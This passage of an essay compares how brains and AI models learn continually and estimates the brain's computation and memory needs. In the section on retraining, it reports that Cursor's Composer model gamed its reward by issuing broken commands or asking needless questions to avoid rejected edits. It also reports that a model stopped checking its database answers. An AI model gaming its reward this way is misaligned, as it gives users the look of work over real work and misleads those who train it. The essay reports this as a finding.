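### How brains keep old memories while forming new ones

A squirrel can learn new things in spring without forgetting what it learned in autumn. The leading explanation for how mammals do this is the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly set out in 1995. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, can store a new experience after a single exposure, while the cortex learns more slowly. During sleep, the hippocampus replays recent experiences, and the cortex takes them in a little at a time along with older memories. This has much the same effect as training the two-weight network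 on alternating autumn and spring examples.

Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe (2025), in *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments*, report that the replay seen in rats that pause after a run also occurs in sleep, when the cells fire in almost the same order as they did along the route. Replay seems to matter for learning. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of activity that accompany replay in sleeping rats, and the rats learned more slowly where the food was in a maze.

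The most famous human evidence comes from Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed most of his hippocampus on both sides in 1953 to treat epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he still remembered much of his childhood, which suggests that those memories no longer depended on the hippocampus. He could also still learn some skills, and over three days he got better at tracing a star while looking at it in a mirror, though he couldn't remember practicing. So the theory doesn't cover all learning. Its two systems also don't seem to be necessary for every kind of lasting memory, since the mutant mice that remembered their route through a maze for weeks had neither a hippocampus nor a neocortex.

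Synapses also change at very different rates, and the changes can last from less than a second to days or longer. In the hippocampus, one kind of change sets in within seconds and needs only one or a few exposures. The brain can also adjust how easily a synapse changes, which may protect important connections while leaving others free to change. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind borrowed this idea for a training method that resists changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The method reduces forgetting, but like the frozen weight in the acorn example, it makes conflicting lessons harder to learn.

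#### What animals do when the rules change

To study how animals deal with change, experimenters reward one rule, such as "choose the left lever", and then switch to another without warning. Durstewitz and colleagues report that animals often work out the new rule within a few trials. Their performance tends to jump instead of climbing gradually, and activity in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, shifts abruptly at the same time. Animals also occasionally try other options while a rule is stable, which is sensible in a world where rules change.

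When a response stops earning rewards, an animal stops making it but doesn't forget it, and the response returns quickly if the rewards resume. Similarly, an engineer would want a language model that learns a company's new filing system to remember the old one, in case it has to use the old one again.

Artificial neural networks can also improve abruptly during ordinary training, so these sudden jumps don't prove that the brain has a learning rule unlike anything in AI. The jumps also needn't involve changes to synapses. Durstewitz and colleagues explain that a network of nerve cells can hold information in a stable pattern of activity and use it to track rewards and adjust its choices without changing any connections. An animal that returns to a familiar rule may be doing something close to in-context learning. Experimenters can't always tell whether an animal is changing its synapses or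 using what it already knows.

This weakens the contrast between a mammal that learns and a model that only reads its context. The remaining difference is that an animal's activity during the day can lastingly change the connections in its brain, whereas a released model's context normally doesn't change its weights.

### Three substitutes

In-context learning is one of three main ways developers can get a model to adapt after its release. It works at once and can last as long as the software keeps supplying the relevant text. Durstewitz and colleagues think it mostly recombines abilities the model acquired in training, so what it can do depends on how much that training covered. A model trained on much of the internet could still do a great deal this way.

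Written memory lets a language model carry lessons from one conversation to the next. *Learning on the Job* tested two models that looked up rules software had written from their past mistakes. It reports that Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often with this memory as with an ordinary searchable database. The memory also enabled the system to solve 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed.

The remaining substitute is to retrain the model on what its users do. Cursor, which makes software for programming with AI, does this with a model called Composer. The company turns users' reactions into rewards, trains the model on them and releases a new version every five hours. In a comparison between versions, users kept the retrained model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, according to daily.dev's summary of the company's account.

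Composer also learned to avoid penalties by issuing broken commands, or by asking unnecessary questions instead of making edits that the user might reject. A dog can similarly learn to avoid punishment by hiding after it chews a shoe. A developer can test a frozen model once and know that users will get the same one, but a model that changes every five hours needs testing after each update.

### Testing notes against weights

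A good substitute for changing a model's weights would have to hold a lot, last a long time and support new skills. Notes do well on the first two, at least in principle.

A context window of a million tokens holds about 17 million bits, at 17 bits per token. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that a language model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, so a model with 9 billion weights could store about 18 billion bits, roughly a thousand times as much as the context window. Notes saved on a disk can hold far more than either, but a note helps only if the software finds it and adds it to the context window when it is needed.

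Notes also last better than weights, because a file stays the same when the model learns something else. Exact figures are a good example. According to Inc. Russia, researchers at Georgia Tech invented 41 scenarios for the years 2030 to 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup, and trained language models on them. Their method, Synapse, raised one model's accuracy to 79%, compared with 54% for an alternative method, and helped most with questions that required connecting several events. But the models were sometimes unreliable about precise numbers, such as the wind speed of an imaginary hurricane, and looking those up in a database still worked better.

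However, notes can interfere with one another much as weights do. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had AI agents save useful instructions while repairing computer code. An instruction that helped with one family of tasks could hurt performance on another. Agents with a single shared memory did slightly worse on average than agents that never updated their memory. Storing each instruction under its own family of tasks solved most of the problem, and in one test raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. Rewriting instructions can also cause something like catastrophic forgetting. In the experiment with three subjects, a method that rewrites the model's instructions improved its finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage.

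In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on a series of realistic tasks and found that simply keeping past experience in the context worked better than using software designed to manage memories. The agents often drew too much from what they had just seen, or failed to reuse what they had learned earlier.

#### New skills

The hardest test for notes is whether they help with tasks that are new to the model. Two experiments from November 2026 had seemingly opposite results on this, even though both used Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights.

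In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing bugs in one codebase or correcting faulty queries to one database. The model worked through each setting's tasks in order, and the researchers scored it on each task before it could learn from that task.

| What carried over between tasks | Average success |
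|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Changes to the weights, from reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Records of past attempts in the context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Records helped the model more than twice as much as changes to its weights did. The model no longer had to rediscover where things were, so it spent less time searching. But on the database tasks, it increasingly submitted answers without running a single query to check them. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking without bringing back the needless searches.

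In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) used puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Across 200 puzzles, 25 rules recurred with new grids. A model could ask for worked examples, but both these and wrong answers used up part of its budget. The researchers measured how much less of its budget a model used than the same model with its memory wiped.

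On familiar rules, GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model, saved 25% by using its own notes. It would probably have saved more with better software. The model had written down every rule, but the software showed it only six entries at a time and selected them before it had any information about the next puzzle. As a result, the model saw the right rule on only 40 of 154 occasions. When the researchers told the model to write, test and save a small program for each rule, the saving rose to 74%.

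On 100 puzzles with unfamiliar rules, notes produced no measurable savings, even when GLM wrote them for the weaker Qwen. But training Qwen's weights to imitate GLM's moves produced savings of 57% on familiar rules and 29% on unfamiliar ones. Qwen then solved about half of the unfamiliar puzzles, up from 18%. Some of the improvement came from learning to use the puzzle software, which the untrained model used so poorly that it did better without it. The rest seems to be a real gain in solving puzzles.

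The answers most likely differ because some tasks called for knowledge and others for skill. A new task in a body of code or a database has the same surroundings as earlier tasks, so facts about those surroundings are useful. Notes about other puzzles provide little of the skill needed to solve an unfamiliar one. Mirtaheri's results also fit this explanation, since records gave the model information while reinforcement learning improved its habits. But the experiments also trained the weights differently. Lenton and colleagues used a stronger teacher, while in the other experiment the model learned only from its own attempts, which is closer to how a squirrel learns.

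Molaison had nearly the opposite problem to a language model that keeps notes. His manual skills improved with practice, even though he couldn't remember practising. A model can read an accurate account of what it practised yesterday, but the practice itself hasn't made it any better. Saved programs are a partial exception, because they let a model store some skills outside its weights. A program can store a rule that turns one grid into another, but nobody knows how to write one for good judgement in a negotiation.

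Both experiments used small models, and larger ones may get much more from their notes. For example, the best models do well on the ARC-AGI-3 games when they can carry forward only notes. Those models already have a lot of general skill, so they may need only the facts of the new situation.

### What Sutton and Javed say

When Sonya Huang argued for memories and context on the podcast, Sutton replied that a language model's structure and concepts come from changes to its weights. He wants those changes to continue rather than happen only once. The results on unfamiliar puzzles support him, but they don't show that a model needs new concepts for most of the work people give it.

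Javed doesn't object to keeping some information in the context, but he thinks a mind must also be able to revise its foundations. His example is people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but some learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. The best-known case is Ian Waterman, who lost the sense through illness at 19.

A machine with fixed weights can adapt to some changes in its body, although a file of notes would not have enabled Waterman to walk. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube, using simulations that varied the cube's weight, the friction and many other conditions. The real hand could still turn the cube when researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied two of its fingers together. It adjusted by using a short-term memory of what had just happened, without changing its weights. But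 the hand had practised for the equivalent of thousands of years under conditions that varied in similar ways, so the result is much weaker evidence that such a machine could adapt to changes its designers had not anticipated.

Javed accepts Cursor's retraining as continual learning but considers it inefficient. The retraining pools data from thousands of people, and he wants to teach his own copy of the model something specific without "fight[ing] with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. Cursor needs to pool data because an update from a single example can damage everything else the model knows. An office assistant that worked for one firm would have only that firm's experience to learn from.

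#### The proposed cure

Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with two methods he is developing at Oak Lab, continual backpropagation and a separate step size for each weight.

The acorn network shows how giving each weight its own step size could help. Suppose the network has been learning for several years. Its oak weight has been corrected upwards every autumn and downwards every spring, while every correction to its autumn weight has been upwards. Sutton's IDBD algorithm gives bigger steps to weights whose corrections keep going in the same direction, so it would make the autumn weight change quickly and the oak weight change slowly.

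If the autumn weight moved ten times as fast, a network that started again from zero would reach a = 0.09 and b = 0.91 in its first autumn. Spring would bring a back to 0, so the network would predict 0.91 the next autumn, having lost 9% of what it had learned instead of half.

The example also explains why Javed doubts that anyone can add the method to an existing model. The network has to learn the step sizes, and today's models never did. The method also depends on past experience correctly indicating which weights should change slowly. If oaks began to produce acorns all year round, the oak weight would be slow to adjust. "Totally curable" is a forecast, since Sutton and Javed describe putting the pieces together as work for the next couple of years.

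Other researchers are trying to change the weights of finished models more selectively. In one experiment, a model edited some of its own weights, and the best edit raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, The Rio Times reports. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions, and three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build up from one session to the next as an animal's would.

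### What only machines can do

Machines can also learn in ways that no animal can. A new robot could start as a copy of an experienced one, as Sutton suggests, and many copies could pool what they learn. In the puzzle experiment, Lenton and colleagues had one model learn from two users with different puzzles at once, and its saving on unfamiliar rules rose from 29% to 40%. Four users gave no further improvement, so pooling has limits, at least on that scale. Pooling could also leak one user's secrets to another.

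Copying also makes it safer for a model to learn. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues could teach a copy of a model Vietnamese, test it and then delete it, leaving the original unchanged. A company could do the same with a model that learns on the job, by training a copy overnight and using it only if it passes tests in the morning. If the training went badly, the company could go back to the previous day's weights, whereas a person who picks up a bad habit has to unlearn it.

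## How much computation a brain performs

The number of copies of a learning machine that a company could run depends on how much hardware each copy needs, and people usually base their guesses on the brain. Training a system takes far more computation than running it, so the two need separate estimates. Even for running, brain activity can't be converted directly into computer operations, because brains don't do arithmetic on numbers as computers do. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that nerve cells are noisy, and that the exact timing of signals and the chemicals around a cell can affect what it does.

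For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimating how much computing would be enough to do any mental task a person can do. That amount may be much more than the minimum needed. He gives his results in FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second).

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) uses a bridge analogy to explain the difference between enough computation and the minimum. Suppose you want to build a bridge from bricks, and the only bridge you know is steel. You might work out that 100,000 bricks are enough to do the steel's job, but someone with a cleverer design might need only a fraction of them. Similarly, you can't learn from studying the brain how little computation a better-designed mind could use.

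### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to reproduce the signals between brain cells, or neurons. Neurons send brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, it makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. A computer can represent this with one operation, by adding the synapse's weight to a running total for the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations in case the real effect is more complicated.

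The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. The low figures and the high figures give

10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Modeling whether each neuron fires takes another 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, depending on the model. For about 10¹¹ neurons, the total is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks learning plausibly fits within the same range, though he is less sure about it. He expects the brain's other signals, such as local electric fields, to add little, because they are mostly slower, rarer or less precise than spikes.

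The functional method starts with the computation needed for a job that one part of the brain does and computers can already do, then scales up to the whole brain. Moravec estimated that a computer could match the retina with 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons or energy use, so matching it would take 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, but it does more. Scaling up from neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain.

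Carlsmith also made an estimate based on the visual cortex. A program that recognises ten pictures a second uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If that program does 1% of the visual cortex's work, and would need 100 times more computation to match human recognition, the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls both assumed figures "very made-up".

The limit method relies on physics. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain's 20 watts could therefore pay for at most

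20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second

Ordinary computer arithmetic erases at least one bit per operation, and erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so no conventional computer running on the brain's power could exceed 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The brain might compute in ways that erase fewer bits, so this isn't a strict ceiling, but several experts told Carlsmith they were confident the true requirement is far lower.

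The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. The research group AI Impacts found that supercomputers with the brain's communication speed perform 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano's looser comparison suggested that one Nvidia chip from 2017 might match the brain, which implies 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. He puts the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. One current data-centre chip can perform more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Researchers haven't narrowed the range much since 2020. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ and gives a range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷.

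### Byrnes's case for a gaming computer

Byrnes considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit. In January 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer of the time could run a human-speed AI able to invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. The computer's graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. His forecast assumes that someone has already found the right method and people have spent a few years making it efficient.

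He starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic method but prefers the low figures for synapses and firing rates. He also thinks one operation per spike is enough, citing a theory in which a neuron's branches mostly check simple conditions, such as whether several inputs arrive together.

Byrnes compares two ways of multiplying numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly in a few steps, or it can simulate a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor, and have the simulated calculator multiply them. The answer is the same, but the simulation has to track thousands of parts and takes much longer. Byrnes thinks simulating neurons is similarly wasteful. Programmers who understood the brain's method could write it directly for a computer, which he guesses would cut the computation by a factor of perhaps 100.

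He doesn't justify that number. The saving also depends on knowing what the neurons are doing. Someone who had never heard of multiplication could still copy a calculator part by part, but wouldn't know which parts to leave out.

David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, told Byrnes that he would allow about 1,000 operations per synapse per second, which gives 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks a computer would have to update around ten quantities for each small section of a neuron, about 100 times a second. His figure would be much lower for a brain that wasn't learning, because the complicated chemistry matters mainly for learning. Byrnes agrees that a real AGI has to keep learning, but he guesses that learning accounts for less than 1% of the brain's signalling.

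Byrnes thinks that if his estimate is off by a factor of 1,000 or more, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and will use bigger computers to compensate.

### How complicated is one neuron?

The calculator comparison is only as good as the assumption that most of a neuron's complexity doesn't matter. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, compare the standard models. The simplest treats a neuron like a leaky bucket that fills with incoming signals, and fires and empties when it reaches a certain level. This takes as few as 4 operations per millisecond. The more realistic Hodgkin–Huxley model tracks the channels that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane, and can take 1,000 or more. For 86 billion neurons, these figures give

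8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 4 × 1,000 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 1,000 × 1,000 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

Both are within Carlsmith's range. A neuron's branches can also do some computing themselves, so modellers often divide the cell into compartments. Some models have thousands, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five may be enough in many situations. Five compartments of the more realistic kind would raise the total to about 4 × 10¹⁷.

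The highest estimates come from work by David Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained a deep neural network to reproduce the behaviour of one simulated cortical neuron. Carlsmith calculated that simulating a whole brain with such networks might need 10²¹ FLOP/s. But in 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same behaviour with fewer than 10,000 parameters, where the earlier network had millions. If a computer uses each parameter once per millisecond, with two operations each time, a whole brain would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is still above Carlsmith's range, but it suggests that the 10²¹ figure was due more to the choice of network than to the neuron itself.

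### How much memory?

A computer can be fast enough for a job and still fail because it can't store the data it needs or fetch it in time. In his estimates, Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory to keep its arithmetic units busy. Byrnes and the AI researcher Jacob Cannell disagree about how much memory that would take.

Byrnes originally estimated that an adult brain stores about 10 gigabytes of learned information. He supposed that a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in language models, such as grammar and celebrity gossip. He guessed that GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, would compress to 100 gigabytes and contains 100 times as much of this knowledge as a person does. That gives one gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex and ten for all of it. Storing 100 bits a second for 25 years would give the same total.

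It amounts to only about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes suggests this is possible because synapses do calculations as well as store information, so a fact used in 1,000 calculations might need 1,000 synapses.

A reader reminded Byrnes of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes estimated the text alone could take up 3 gigabytes or more, and in 2024 he raised his limit to 100 gigabytes. He kept his forecast about the gaming computer, but the higher limit makes it harder to defend. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and can read 1,000 gigabytes a second. It could read 10 gigabytes of knowledge 100 times a second, but 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit in its memory. His best reply is that a mind doesn't consult everything it knows for every thought. For example, you may not notice that a painting looks like an old drawing of you until a friend mentions the drawing.

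In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates the brain's memory from its number of synapses, assuming that each stores about 5 bits. For 10¹⁴ synapses, the total is about 62 terabytes. The 5-bit assumption fits a 2015 study by Thomas Bartol and colleagues, who found about 26 distinguishable sizes of synapse in a rat's hippocampus, equivalent to 4.7 bits. Cannell thinks a single graphics chip from 2021 had enough arithmetic speed to run a brain-sized network, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) assumes ten times as many synapses and estimates that their weights alone would take a petabyte, or 1,000 terabytes.

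Current chips have more memory than those of 2021. Nvidia's B300, a data-centre chip from 2025, has 288 gigabytes. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each processor in China's LineShine supercomputer has the same total, but only 32 gigabytes of it is fast.

| What the memory has to hold | Size | Chips with 288 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned information, Byrnes's first estimate | 10 gigabytes | 1 |
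| Learned information, Byrnes's later estimate | 100 gigabytes | 1 |
| 5 bits for each of 10¹⁴ synapses | 62 terabytes | about 220 |
| 1 byte for each of 10¹⁵ synapses | 1 petabyte | about 3,500 |

Cannell also told Byrnes that a graphics card's advertised speed is misleading, because the card reaches that speed only when it uses each weight many times after fetching it from memory. A single brain-like network would use each weight about once per step, so the card would spend most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. He estimated that fetching the weights of 10¹⁴ synapses fast enough would take about 100 cards.

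That objection is much more serious for a hobbyist than for a company. Cannell notes that 1,000 chips holding one brain-sized network could run about 1,000 copies of it at once, because all the copies can use each weight the chips fetch. A company would therefore need only about one chip per copy, but nobody could run even one copy at home, because holding the network would still take all 1,000 chips.

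Cannell and Byrnes also disagree about whether a machine could store knowledge more compactly than the brain does. Cannell argues that compactly stored knowledge takes more computation to use. Byrnes replies that GPT-3 stores its knowledge compactly, yet seems to use about a tenth as much computation as the brain's language areas for a comparable thought. His comparison assumes that one step of GPT-3 roughly equals a third of a second of human thinking, which is little more than a guess.

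Byrnes has since accepted that a learner benefits from much more capacity than its final knowledge would fill, because it has to keep track of many unlikely ideas in case the evidence for one of them builds up. A model with frozen weights doesn't need most of this extra capacity, but an agent that keeps changing its weights, as Sutton wants, may need it. The argument that a single gaming card is enough is therefore weakest for agents that learn most like animals. Byrnes still expects engineers to find ways around the problem.

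### What 20 watts shows

The brain's power use doesn't measure how much computing it does, because some of the energy goes to moving signals. Sending a spike along a nerve fibre, for example, uses energy over the fibre's whole length just to carry a signal from one place to another. The brain's low power use also doesn't prove that a silicon chip could do the same work on 20 watts.

Cannell argues that evolution has brought a brain of that size to within a factor of ten or so of the physical limits. He estimates that graphics chips use about 30 times as much energy as a brain for similar arithmetic. The gap is far larger for moving data. Reading 10¹⁵ bits from memory 3 centimetres away takes nearly 3,000 joules, so doing this 100 times a second would take about 300 kilowatts, or about 15,000 times what a brain uses.

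Byrnes thinks such differences hardly matter, because electricity is cheap. Even if a computer needed 1,000 times as much power as a brain, the bill would be

20 watts × 1,000 = 20 kilowatts

20 kilowatts × $0.10 per kilowatt-hour = $2 an hour

Cooling would add a little, but the total would still be below his local minimum wage. At Cannell's figure of 300 kilowatts, the cost would be $30 an hour, which is less than many professionals earn. Copies running on the same chips would split much of that cost. So the brain's efficiency is a poor argument that AGI would be too expensive to run.

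Power matters much more to a robot that has to carry its own supply. A battery of 2 kilowatt-hours, about what some current humanoids have, would run a 20-kilowatt computer for six minutes. The robot could rely on a data centre over a wireless connection, but then it couldn't function without a signal.

Javed told Sequoia Capital that Oak Lab's target, an agent with a trillion weights on 20 watts, is impossible with current technology, since just keeping that many weights in memory would probably use more power. He thinks it could become possible in five to ten years with the right algorithms. Sutton's reasoning is that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about 100-fold in ten years:

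2^(120 ÷ 18) ≈ 100

The plan is then plausible if engineers could build the same agent today on 2,000 watts, and Javed believes they could do better. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights would fill four B300 chips, which together can draw more than 4,000 watts. Sutton's starting point is therefore ambitious but not absurd. His forecast of a 100-fold improvement is more doubtful. Cannell thinks chips are only 10 to 100 times less efficient than physics allows. If that is right, the improvement would take chips to the physical limit or past it.

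A trillion is also a hundredth of the lower estimate for the number of synapses in the brain. If one weight is equivalent to one synapse, Oak Lab could meet its target and still be 100 times less efficient than a brain.

### Copying a brain

Engineers could in principle do without a theory of intelligence by copying a brain in enough detail. Zanichelli and colleagues call such a copy an emulation if it behaves like the original for the same internal reasons, and a simulation if it only produces the same behaviour. A language model trained on your diary might imitate your style, but it would probably make something up if you asked it about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

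Computers can already run networks with as many neurons and synapses as a human brain. Feng and colleagues ran one with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, which sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That figure is the machine's speed during the run, not the speed needed to simulate a brain in real time. They used brain scans to set how strongly each region connects to the others, but the individual connections are random. *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, by Tangermann, reports Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex's response to a similar project announced by a German team. He said that researchers can make simulations the size of a brain but not simulations of the brain.

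The LineShine network needed at least 4,608 of the supercomputer's nodes to fit in memory, which together have about 2.7 petabytes. Feng and colleagues also developed a way to save memory by regenerating a synapse from a formula each time a spike uses it. In a test on less than 1% of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use by 78%. Regenerating synapses works only because they never change. A brain that learned would have to store what it had learned. The team left learning out because there isn't enough biological evidence on how to model it across the whole brain.

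Zanichelli and colleagues likewise conclude that memory and the connections between chips, rather than arithmetic, are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains. That supports Cannell if the aim is to copy a brain, but it doesn't refute Byrnes, who expects engineers to program the brain's method directly instead of copying its parts.

Simulating neurons more realistically takes far more computation. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a 2025 simulation of a mouse's cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on 145,728 nodes of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. A human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons as the simulation.

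The lack of data is an even bigger obstacle than hardware. No one has recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how strongly each connection acts. But mapping is getting cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a wiring diagram of the mouse brain could take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 emulation report, now thinks it could take about five years and $100 million. He predicts in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that a human brain will be emulated within the next few decades.

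A Stanford project that began in November 2026 plans to train a digital twin of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or would be useful.

The most advanced brain simulations are of fruit flies. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. But Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that the model can't form memories, because it has no rules for changing its synapses. A real fruit fly can learn within minutes to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock.

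## Whether human-level learning needs today's hardware

Computers have become many billions of times faster since Turing proposed his child machine, and researchers have also learned much more about how to program them. Because hardware and programming advanced together, the history of AI doesn't show whether a machine that learns as people do requires today's chips or only the right idea.

Image recognition is a typical case. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits. In 2012 AlexNet, a far bigger network of the same type, beat every rival at labelling photographs. AlexNet used some new techniques, but it also had over a million labelled pictures and fast graphics chips. The 23-year wait can be cited as evidence that hardware matters most, although the new techniques also give some support to the view that ideas do.

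### A lifetime of computation

One way to estimate what human-level learning needs is to treat growing up as a training run. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match a brain, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Forecasters call the total computation a human brain performs over a lifetime the "lifetime anchor". Carlsmith's main range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, gives a lifetime total of 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

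AI companies have already exceeded all of these figures. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 500 lifetimes of computation at the central estimate and five at the highest. The computation used in leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Companies rarely publish such numbers, and Epoch AI marks some of its estimates as speculative, including 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4.

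Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could train 23 models the size of GPT-4 every month. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the site could perform about 460 lifetimes of computation a month, or one every hour and a half.

If 10²⁴ FLOP is enough, hardware stopped being the obstacle to training several years ago. But the figure could be much too low, because it leaves out evolution and is based on the assumption that computers can learn as efficiently as brains do.

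### Cotra's report

The best-known attempt to deal with these problems is a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She wanted to know when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation the training would take, then projected how soon higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms would make it affordable.

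For the amount of computation, she used several comparisons with biology. The largest, the evolution anchor, covers all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at a time, that each performed about as much computation as a tiny roundworm (10⁴ FLOP/s), and that this went on for about 10¹⁶ seconds:

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Shulman and Bostrom's simplest calculation is based instead on the number of nerve cells, and gives about 3 × 10⁴⁴ for a billion years. Both figures are over a hundred trillion times Grok 4's.

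*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) objects that what individual worms compute has no bearing on how humans evolved, so a total made up mostly of worms' computation is meaningless. That is a good reason not to treat 10⁴¹ as a likely requirement, but the figure may still work as a very generous upper limit, for the case where engineers find no better method than rerunning evolution.

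Cotra put most of her weight between the two extremes. For her middle anchors, she assumed a neural network about as powerful as a brain and estimated how much training it would need based on how existing networks scale. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) gives her overall result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

#### Why she gave a lifetime so little weight

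Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight. She first multiplied it by about 1,000, to 10²⁷ FLOP, because she expected computers to learn less efficiently than brains. Many networks already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. In a rough survey by Paul Christiano, human technology also took 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as its natural counterparts, and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture.

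Even the adjusted figure seemed too low to her. It implied a substantial chance that someone could have trained transformative AI with less computation than AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft II program, which took about 10²³ FLOP to train. It also implied a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion would have been enough. Several companies could have afforded that, but none had done it. The anchor also fitted badly with what she knew about neural networks, because it seemed to require a network that took at most a thousandth of a brain's computation to run and could learn from examples only a few seconds long.

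The adjusted anchor looks better now than it did in 2020. Training Grok 4 took half of 10²⁷ FLOP, and at the recent rate of growth other developers have probably passed that figure since. The strongest models now write most of the leading companies' code, and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, as Hindustan Times reported. Whether such models are transformative is debatable. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 none of six models, including the two strongest, met the institute's standard for an employee on its own work. But if these models or their immediate successors turn out to be transformative, the anchor deserved more than 5%.

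### Byrnes's defence of the lifetime anchor

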